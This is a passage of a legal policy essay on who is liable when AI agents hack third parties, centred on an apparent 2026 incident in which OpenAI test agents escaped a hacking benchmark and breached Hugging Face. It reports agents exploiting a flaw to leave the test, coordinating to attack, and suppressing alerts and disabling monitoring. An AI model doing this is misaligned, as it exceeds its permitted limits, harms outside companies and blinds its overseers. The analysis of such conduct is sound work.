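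The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. Copying a file does not obviously qualify, because the definition leaves out confidentiality. Running code on dozens of servers probably does, since Hugging Face could no longer trust those machines and had to rebuild them. Loss is separate and mainly covers the victim's costs, such as investigating the intrusion and restoring the system, and Hugging Face must have had many such costs.

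### Why intent is the obstacle

In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the part of the Act on obtaining information, partly to avoid punishing people who access someone else's files by accident. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to break into the computers inside the test, which OpenAI was entitled to attack. There is no evidence that anyone at the company meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

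Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, distinguishes three situations. A user who tells an agent to break into a company has the necessary intent, and the agent is just a tool. A user who gives a vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills may be liable if the break-in was foreseeable enough for the user to count as a knowing participant. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator (whoever runs it) could have anticipated, criminal intent is very hard to prove. OpenAI had given its agents a specific task in a closed environment, which helps its defence. But it was testing their ability to exploit software, so it is not very surprising that agents chosen for that skill used it to get out.

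A prosecutor might argue wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court required a deliberate effort to avoid the truth and made clear that even recklessness is not enough. OpenAI had received warnings since May, but its managers appear to have misunderstood them, which is different from deliberately avoiding them.

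Developers will find it harder to claim surprise next time. Alston & Bird's doubts about proving intent depend on there having been no similar incidents before, and since July every frontier developer has known that agents can leave a test. If Anthropic repeated its tests under the same conditions, it could expect a few more break-ins. Running the tests anyway would be good evidence of recklessness, but it would not show that anyone intended Claude to enter a real company's computers.

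Human supervision will rarely supply the missing intent either, because a person cannot have intended a step they did not know about until it was over. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told senators in September that agents often act too fast and too much for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

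### Whether recklessness is enough

Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act covers reckless damage only when the access was intentional. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". (A protected computer is, in practice, almost any computer connected to the internet.) Some lawyers think the mention of recklessness means the Act already covers cases where no person intended the intrusion. A legal note on Mondaq (2026) argues that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards deliberately off and a restricted link to the outside world. That is a reasonable description of what OpenAI did, but such recklessness would not make the access intentional.

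The neighbouring provisions support this reading:

| Provision of section 1030 | What the defendant must do | Harm, and the mental state required for it |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | Obtains information; no damage needed |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Intentionally causes damage |
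| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Recklessly causes damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Causes damage and loss, with no mental state required |

Congress wrote three different standards for damage in subsection (a)(5), so it could have made reckless access a crime if it had wanted to.

The precedents in the Mondaq note have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers in 1988. Like an AI agent, the program could act without further instructions, and Morris had not meant to disable any computers. But he had written it to enter other people's computers, and misjudged only how much harm it would do. The other case,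 *Bowen v. Porsche*, was about a remote software update that Porsche sent intentionally and that damaged cars. Both cases help a prosecutor who can prove that a defendant intended the access but not the damage, whereas in July OpenAI intended neither the access nor the damage.

A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI, including AI agents, to access computers illegally. This may help against criminals who send agents to steal data, but the order can't lower the standard of intent, because only Congress can change the offence.

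### When the victim sues

Section 1030(g) of the Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or a court order, without waiting for a prosecutor to act. In most business cases, the loss must reach $5,000 within a year. The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until about July 2028. It would need to show only that its claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

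But Hugging Face would still have to prove a violation, including intentional access. Mondaq suggests that victims might sue for recklessness or foreseeability, but nothing in section 1030(g) makes either one a violation. The section also bars claims for negligent software design, which would probably defeat the argument that OpenAI trained its models badly. The federal civil claim is therefore poorly suited to the July attack, even though the victim, the culprit and the costs are unusually easy to identify.

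State law is being tested earlier, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the group rejects the excuse that "an AI did it", while OpenAI points to its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. California's computer-access law is broader than the federal one because it also covers anyone who causes access, as the Ninth Circuit noted in the Amazon case. This may get the plaintiffs past the dispute over access, but state hacking laws generally require knowing or intentional conduct, so they may then face the same problem as a federal prosecutor.

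### The same gap in British law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 avoids some of the difficulty American law has with access. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing any computer, including their own, to perform a function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. A British prosecutor would therefore not need to decide whether OpenAI or its agents entered Hugging Face. To prove the act, though not the intent, it would be enough that OpenAI's staff had set the agents running.

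The prosecution would then fail on the mental element, because the defendant must intend to secure access and know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3, which covers acts that impair a computer, accepts recklessness about the impairment but still requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised. Both this law and the American one target people who knowingly enter without authorisation, and the resemblance between section 3 and section 1030(a)(5)(B) suggests that the problem is not just a result of how the American statute was drafted.

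Laws of this type also discourage developers from monitoring their agents. An engineer who sees an agent inside another company's servers and lets it continue is in far more legal danger than one who never looked. The doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, corrects this only in extreme cases. A developer that cuts monitoring just to save money faces less risk under hacking law than one that monitors closely but reacts slowly.

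### Why a company answers for its employees but not its models

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, however carefully it had hired, trained or instructed him. Weil uses this comparison in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* to explain *respondeat superior*, or "let the master answer". This doctrine is the main form of vicarious liability, in which one party is liable for another's wrongful act. In the United States it also applies to crimes, so a company can be convicted for an offence that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit.

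The doctrine makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, so it applies only if the employee has committed one. An AI agent cannot commit a wrong, because the law places no duties on it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Dickinson Wright thinks this is bad for companies, since they cannot claim that their software acted outside the scope of its work. That is true where liability depends only on what happened, as when an agent places an order by mistake. Where the law requires intent, however, treating the agent as an instrument helps the company, because a court has to find the intent in a person, and in July there may have been no person who intended the intrusion.

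California has passed a law that stops defendants from escaping civil liability merely because an AI system acted autonomously. But the law does not make the AI system a wrongdoer whose conduct a court could attribute to the company, so a plaintiff still has to show that the company itself did something wrong. Weil expects this to be difficult for Hugging Face, for reasons that fall under negligence law.

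### Duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, develops one proposed solution, which is to give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. A legislature could forbid agents from doing certain things that are illegal for a person, such as entering a computer without permission. An agent could not own property or sue anyone, and it would not face prison. But its breach of a duty would count as a legal wrong, so the law could hold a company liable for its agent's breach, as it does for an employee's. Developers would also train agents to refuse illegal acts, even when users ask for them. Research on "legal alignment" covers the technical side, including how an agent should interpret a law when it is unclear how the law applies.

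The events of 2026 show why training alone is not enough. OpenAI's specification for how its models should behave already forbade what they did in July. Some agents refused to join in, but one took another agent's message as permission. If OpenAI had been automatically liable for that mistake, it would have had a stronger reason to make the refusals reliable.

Courts would also need a way to judge an agent's state of mind. Agents often write out their reasoning, which in one respect would give courts better evidence than they have in most human trials. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, cites outside investigators for the claim that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assigned scope. But what a model writes does not always reveal what caused its behaviour, and a developer could train a model to write reasoning that looks more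 innocent. An outward standard would be simpler, such as whether a careful person with the same information would have stopped. Civil courts routinely apply that kind of standard, but it is much harder to apply to a crime that requires intentional access.

Weil notes that the employment analogy would limit developers' liability. A nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm by working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Similarly, a developer would be liable for a model that broke the law while pursuing its assigned task, but probably not for one that pursued a goal it had picked up in training and the developer never intended. Under this rule, OpenAI would have been liable for the July intrusion, because the agents were pursuing a good score on the benchmark. The Claude and Medicare intrusions also arose from assigned tasks.

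The exception would therefore have made no difference to the known cases, but it would excuse developers from the most frightening ones. It also seems to stretch the analogy too far, because a developer's training produces a model's goals, including the unwanted ones, whereas a nightclub does not create its bouncer's jealousy. A legislature that gave agents duties could make developers liable in both situations. Courts would then not have to work out what goal a model was pursuing from records that the defendant controls.

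### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In early October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Murphy, a Democrat, announced a more direct approach, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend hacking law without giving agents any duties. (Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes, is a separate bill.) MeriTalk reports that the Hawley-Murphy bill would apply provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers who failed to implement reasonable safeguards would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask courts to block hacking offences by either group.

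In July OpenAI was both operator and developer. It knowingly ran the agents, so its liability as an operator under the bill would depend on whether the agent or the operator has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's description, it appears to be the agent. That would be close to an employer's liability, and OpenAI would have trouble escaping it because some of its agents saw the problem and continued. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which suggests that the operator has to be reckless. OpenAI could then argue that it had isolated its agents and had not expected them to get out, though the warnings since May would count against it. Neither reading would require proof that a person intended the access.

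The developer's offence would depend on what counts as a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring that ability. Weil does not think OpenAI's precautions were obviously careless. A prosecutor would reply that OpenAI had not switched on monitoring for its riskiest tests. Anthropic's case looks easier to prosecute, since someone could have checked whether the test machines were connected to the internet. However, Irregular helped to run those tests, so the court would first have to decide which company was the operator.

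The bill might not cover the Medicare case, because no one has reported that the agent damaged anything. The government may have spent enough on its response to count as a loss, but a rule based on damage or loss will miss some intrusions that do little harm and still reveal a serious problem.

Court orders could help after a first incident. A state attorney general who learned of the July attack could have asked a court, perhaps before the next escape on 20 September, to halt similar tests until OpenAI showed it could contain them. A court order would not have prevented the July attack, because no public official knew the test was happening.

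Some objections to the bill are political. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, and RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) doubts that the bill can pass in the current Congress. The article also warns that heavy liability would slow American companies in their competition with China, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison has some force when criminals misuse a model that somebody else made, but it doesn't fit the July intrusion, which a developer's own model carried out during a test without any criminal directing it.

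Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to making law from a single incident. He was discussing a bill that would require AI companies to build in a kill switch, but his argument applies here too. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says that a system "was directed to do something, and then did it", and warns that companies may meet a legal minimum and do no more. His description of the attack is a good reason to hold the operator responsible, since OpenAI gave the directions. His worry about minimum standards is more serious, because a jury will tend to regard whatever most developers do as reasonable, and in 2026 most of them were using test environments that leaked.

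The bill's weakest point is that it would punish people for what they failed to foresee. The phrase "had reason to know" covers carelessness, and Murphy has said that heads of AI companies could face prison. Someone may also know that a model can exploit software without knowing that it will escape a test and attack a particular company. It would be fairer to reserve prison for those who knew of a specific danger and ignored it, and to leave other cases to civil liability.

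Severe penalties could also discourage testing. A developer has to weaken some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and each successful test gives the developer more knowledge that a prosecutor can use against it. Contractors such as Irregular could face criminal charges as operators for work meant to make models safer. The words "had reason to know" reduce the temptation to stay ignorant, because a developer that skipped the tests could still be liable, but they don't tell an honest tester in advance what is legal. Congress could protect tests in which someone has independently checked that the machines cannot reach the internet and that people can stop the run immediately. Neither the July tests nor the Claude tests would have qualified.

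## Compensation: fault, strict liability and insurance

A victim who cannot prove that anyone intended a break-in can still sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The Trump administration is relying heavily on such lawsuits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, expect existing liability law to work better than new rules. But she found few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful a developer has to be.

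The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of this policy because the victim faces few of the usual obstacles to compensation. OpenAI has identified itself and published an account of what it did, and it can afford to pay. Hugging Face nevertheless seems to have no plans to sue, according to Weil. If it sued, it would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and a loss the law compensates.

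### A negligence claim, step by step

Duty is probably the easiest part to establish. OpenAI ran the agents itself, and courts readily find that people must take care not to injure others through their own activities. A claim against a developer would be harder if a customer had been running the agent, because courts hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's misconduct. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law is unsettled on whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

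Hugging Face would probably struggle to prove breach. It would have to show what a reasonable developer does when it trains, tests and contains a frontier model, and that OpenAI did less. No court has set that standard, and developers cannot yet verify that a model will behave as intended. Weil thinks the best argument would be that OpenAI should not have relaxed the models' safeguards, but he is not sure it would succeed, given what OpenAI knew and the value of seeing what a less restricted model can do.

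OpenAI could be held liable even if it showed that its rivals were just as lax. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could say the same of developers that tested hacking agents without live monitoring. That ruling would be easier to justify now that developers know their agents can escape. California claims that even the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also points to OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company had suppressed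 alerts and disabled monitoring.

The defendant holds most of the evidence about breach. American plaintiffs can demand internal documents, but usually only after a judge has found their complaint plausible, and a victim who knows nothing about how a developer runs its tests will struggle to write one that is. Hugging Face could use OpenAI's technical report. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would have had a detailed record of the attack but would not have known whom to sue.

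To prove causation, the victim must show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had been careful, and that it was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. OpenAI's own estimate that monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach is unusually helpful evidence on the first point. On the second, OpenAI could argue that nobody expected agents to find an unknown software flaw, organise themselves on a message board and attack a company that had nothing to do with the test. It could also say that Hugging Face's security was partly to blame, which would reduce the damages in most American states.

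Even a victim who proves all this may not be compensated, because negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. It usually gives a stranger nothing for purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from an injury or physical damage. The English case of *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973) shows how fine the distinction can be. A contractor cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled and the profit on it, but not the profit on the batches it could not melt while the power was off. California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, when it rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Courts fear that a single accident could otherwise create liability to a vast number of people and businesses.

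Hugging Face's losses were largely staff time, new credentials and rebuilt machines. It could argue that running hostile code on a server damages the server, but the hardware still worked, and American courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The rule therefore protects victims of agents unevenly. A patient hurt when an agent shuts down a hospital's computers can claim for the physical injury, but a company that spends millions checking whether an intruder is still in its network may recover nothing in negligence.

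### What California's AB 316 changes

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in such claims from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" if they developed, modified or used the AI. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the law applies to the whole chain of companies, from the one that trained the model to the one that deployed it. OpenAI could not avoid liability in a Californian court by blaming the agent that posted "GO".

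AB 316 does not introduce strict liability, which is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. The plaintiff must still prove every element of negligence, including breach, for which there is no settled standard. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others. They can also present much of the forbidden defence in a permitted form. OpenAI could use the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what the agents did, instead of arguing that the agents acted on their own.

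Even without a statute forbidding the defence, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. Daniel Gervais and John Nay would go further than AB 316. They propose that courts attribute an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it, after considering factors such as how far the agent departed from its instructions and whether anyone can reconstruct why it did so, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. That would help a court decide whose conduct to examine, but a negligence claim would still depend on whether that conduct was careless.

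### When a safeguard is worth its price

Learned Hand also gave American law its best-known test of negligence. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if they leave out a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. This condition is written B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of an accident, and L is the size of the loss.

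Suppose a developer wants to test an agent that has a 4 per cent chance of escaping and costing another company $100 million. Better isolation would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 2 per cent, reducing the expected loss by $2 million (0.02 × $100 million). Because the isolation would cost more than it saves, the developer is not negligent if it goes without. If the agent then escapes, the victim bears the whole $100 million.

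Under strict liability the developer would have to pay the $100 million. It would still skip the safeguard, because the safeguard and the remaining risk would together cost it $7 million, compared with an expected liability of $4 million without the safeguard. But the victim gets paid, and the developer has to count the $4 million when it decides whether to run the test. If the test is worth only $3 million to the developer, it will cancel the test under strict liability but run it under negligence. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for a cheaper safeguard that no plaintiff would have thought of.

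Now suppose an escape would cost $1 billion. The safeguard saves $20 million in expectation, so leaving it out is clearly negligent. But a developer with $200 million in assets cannot lose more than that. It is judgment-proof for the other $800 million, so the threat of liability only partly deters it.

| Loss and developer's assets | Rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | Developer's expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
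|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m, can pay in full | Negligence | $0 | $5m | Leave it out |
| $100m, can pay in full | Strict liability | $4m | $7m | Leave it out |
| $1bn, can pay in full | Negligence | $40m | $5m | Install it |
| $1bn, can pay in full | Strict liability | $40m | $25m | Install it |
| $1bn, assets of $200m | Negligence | $8m | $5m | Install it |
| $1bn, assets of $200m | Strict liability | $8m | $9m | Leave it out |

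In the last case, strict liability gives the developer less incentive to add the safeguard than negligence does. A developer that takes due care owes nothing under negligence, so the safeguard removes its whole expected bill of $8 million. Under strict liability it would still be liable for the 2 per cent risk that remains, so the safeguard saves it only $4 million. But negligence has this advantage only if courts recognise it every time. If victims could prove negligence in only half of cases, a careless developer's expected bill would fall to $4 million, and it would leave out the safeguard under negligence as well. Given the obstacles Hugging Face would face, the share would probably be lower than half.

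The invented numbers also hide the main difficulty, which is that no one can yet estimate P or L for a frontier agent with any confidence. California makes a similar comparison without the arithmetic in its nuisance claim. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would deter developers better than small penalties do. Those profits may be very hard to calculate for a research model that never had customers.

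### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that developing frontier AI should count as an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts already impose strict liability on people who blast with explosives, dust crops or keep wild animals, because these activities stay dangerous however careful people are. Weil does not consider OpenAI's precautions in July obviously careless, but they still failed, and he sees strict liability as meant for this kind of remaining risk. Strict liability would also spare the victim having to prove what a careful developer would have done.

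The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* gives courts six factors to weigh:

- how high the risk is
- how great the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The *Restatement (Third)* reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

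Testing a frontier model's hacking skills with its safeguards off meets some of these criteria well. Only a few companies do it, and the harm could be great. Location matters little for software, although a machine with internet access is a worse place for such a test. The testing also shows developers which models are dangerous, and that value counts against strict liability.

Whether care could have removed the risk depends on the case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a toxic chemical leak from a railway car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that such leaks come from carelessness, for example in maintaining the car, which negligence law can deal with. The Claude intrusions look much the same, since a basic check would have found the open internet connection. The July attack supports Weil's argument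 better because the agents got out through a flaw that nobody knew about, although OpenAI had missed several warnings by then.

The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. An agent that attacked a power grid could cause extensive physical harm, but Hugging Face suffered none, and strict liability usually covers only the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. A court could therefore accept everything Weil says about frontier AI and still award Hugging Face nothing. Courts have also been slow to extend strict liability to new activities.

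Legislatures could avoid both problems. Weil mentions bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers liable, however careful they had been, for an AI system's conduct that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. This would apply when neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was careless. The rule would be close to an employer's vicarious liability, and Hugging Face would have to show only that a person who did the same thing would have committed a civil wrong against it.

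### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability doesn't address losses too large for anyone to pay. Weil proposes charging developers for those risks when a smaller accident reveals them. A developer whose agent escapes and does modest harm would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages in proportion to the catastrophe it had risked. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a report by Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover uninsurable catastrophic risks.

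Suppose, for example, that a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 2 per cent chance of a small escape that costs a victim $5 million. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million, but the developer could never pay the full $1 trillion. If courts added $500 million in punitive damages to every small escape, the developer's expected bill would rise by 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

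American courts would probably not approve that award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 100 times. Courts may consider the harm that the plaintiff itself could have suffered. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that would include nearly all the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and an honest mistake in a test would not qualify.

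There is also the practical objection that the jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, with paid experts on both sides. A tenfold difference in that estimate would change the award tenfold. Weil acknowledges that the risk in July may have been small, since the agents were seeking only the benchmark's answers, but he adds that once they had broken out, this narrow aim was the only barrier left. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a regulator to investigate, but a poor basis for setting the award.

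### Would strict liability backfire?

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would discourage testing. A developer that pays for harm after release as well as during testing has a good reason to test, because finding a problem early saves money. But tests of hacking skill mostly concern what criminals could do with a model, and the criminals are liable for that, at least in theory. If developers pay for accidents in these tests but not for the misuse the tests help prevent, they pay for testing but get little of the benefit. A strict rule should therefore either make developers pay for some misuse or be more lenient about accidents in properly isolated tests.

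Strict liability could also make developers more secretive about their involvement in an incident. A company that comes forward, as OpenAI did in July, can still argue under negligence that it was careful, but under strict liability, identifying itself practically concedes the case. A penalty for concealment, well above the ordinary damages, would deal with this problem. Strict liability would, however, give a developer less reason to hide records of how carefully it ran a test, since care would no longer decide the outcome.

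Strict liability may favour large companies, because they can absorb a loss that would ruin a start-up. Some of this advantage is justified. If a small developer can compete only because its victims would never be paid, it has been passing its costs on to them. But the advantage would be unfair if insurers charged small developers more than their risk warranted, or refused to cover them because they were too much trouble to assess.

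### Bills in Congress and the states

Senator Josh Hawley and his Democratic colleague Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley asked why a parent can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a harmful AI system, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy's suicide, a federal court in Florida let a product-liability claim go ahead against the developer of a chatbot app. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court held the app could be a product because the claim was about its design, not the ideas it expressed.

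The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat every AI system as a product. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". Financial loss would count as harm, which would remove the problem of purely economic loss. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The bill defines a product's design to include unexpected skills and behaviour.

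The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, objects that the bill's findings rely on chatbot cases in which no court had yet found anyone liable. Under the bill, victims would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill does not define.

Hugging Face would face two other problems. The bill's strict liability route requires a defect "at the time of sale or distribution", and OpenAI never sold or distributed the research model that did most of the damage. The bill also lists who may sue: the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The list omits companies, although the bill's section on developers is headed "harm to business or consumer". This may be a drafting mistake, but a court could well read the list literally. If Congress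 fixed both points, Hugging Face might even be able to sue under the act over the July attack, because the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, whenever the harm occurred.

A newer proposal is more relevant to the 2026 intrusions. On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, Targeted News Service reports. The draft is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Most victims of those intrusions were third parties who had never used the agents that broke in. Trahan has not yet formally introduced the draft, so its wording may change considerably.

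Other proposals would help users more than bystanders. A pending New Jersey bill, A5607, would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries to their users, according to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill would not help a company that an agent attacks from outside. Judging from Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act resembles the AI LEAD Act and covers financial harm as well.

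### Europe's product liability directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to victims.

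None of this helps Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. Their heirs can take over a claim, and so can an insurer that has already paid the victim. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for such purposes. A photographer may have a claim if an agent deletes their family pictures. An individual whose data an agent only copies has no claim under the directive, because copying does not destroy or corrupt the data.

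Whether the directive covers internal use is less clear than whether the AI LEAD Act does. Under the directive, putting a product into service includes its first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even if no one has sold it. A developer might meet that definition by running a research model in Paris, but probably not by running it in San Francisco.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped companies. It would have kept each country's fault rules but made them easier to use. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presumed that the defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an agent breaks into a European company's systems,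 the company therefore depends on national law for compensation, and that law varies a lot. French courts generally compensate economic loss caused by carelessness, while German law mostly does so only in special situations.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Who could claim | Could Hugging Face have used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill | Individuals and attorneys general | Probably not: it is a company, and OpenAI never released the main model |
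| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Third parties harmed by developers' agents | Possibly, depending on the final text |
| Rhode Island and New York bills | Introduced | Victims of conduct that would be a civil wrong by a human | Probably, if enacted |
| New Jersey A5607 | In committee | Chatbot users | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Natural persons | No |

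### The British view, and contracts that shift the blame

British lawyers have been less worried. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, and in July 2026 it published a statement on harm caused by AI. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* summarises the taskforce's view that AI systems have no legal personality, that a person or company must therefore answer for what the systems do, and that existing contract and negligence law is generally adequate. Professionals might sometimes be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

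The Taskforce says that English courts have the concepts to decide these cases, while Weil argues that victims will often lose them. Both can be true, because a court can reach a clear answer and still leave the loss with the victim. A legal system that always did this would give certainty, but it would not be well prepared for autonomous AI.

The Taskforce expects companies to settle most questions of responsibility by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider has already updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term binds only those who agree to it, so it could not stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI. But if a customer's agent breaks into someone else's system, the victim may sue the customer, who may then be unable to recover anything from the model's developer.

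This puts the cost on the party that can do less about it. A customer can limit the agent's access, but it cannot retrain the model and often cannot see how it works. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in this way. It would also protect victims by letting them sue the customer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The customer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but an insolvent developer could not repay it.

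### Insurers as private regulators

Insurance makes victims more likely to be paid and can make companies more careful. An insurer has to estimate a client's risk to set a price, so it may inspect the client, demand safeguards and offer discounts for installing them. In the invented example, an insurer would have to charge at least $4 million to cover a 4 per cent chance of losing $100 million, and could take off $2 million if the developer improved its isolation. That discount would not persuade the developer to spend $5 million on the improvement. But an insurer that had seen many tests go wrong might know of a cheaper fix, such as sending an engineer to confirm that the test machines cannot reach the internet, and could require it in every policy.

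AI is hard to insure. Insurers prefer many similar clients who suffer losses at different times, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. As Weil and colleagues point out, many products depend on the same few models, so one fault can cause losses in all of them at once. They think the worst cases could cost hundreds of billions of dollars and strain insurers' capacity to cover them. There are also few records of past losses. Anthropic's review of its test runs indicates roughly how often one company's tests went wrong under one set of conditions, but not what an intrusion costs.

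Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. A business that uses agents may therefore be solely responsible for their mistakes under the developer's contract, and its own insurer may not pay for them. This would give the business a strong incentive to supervise its agents, but a small business could go bankrupt before its victims received much compensation.

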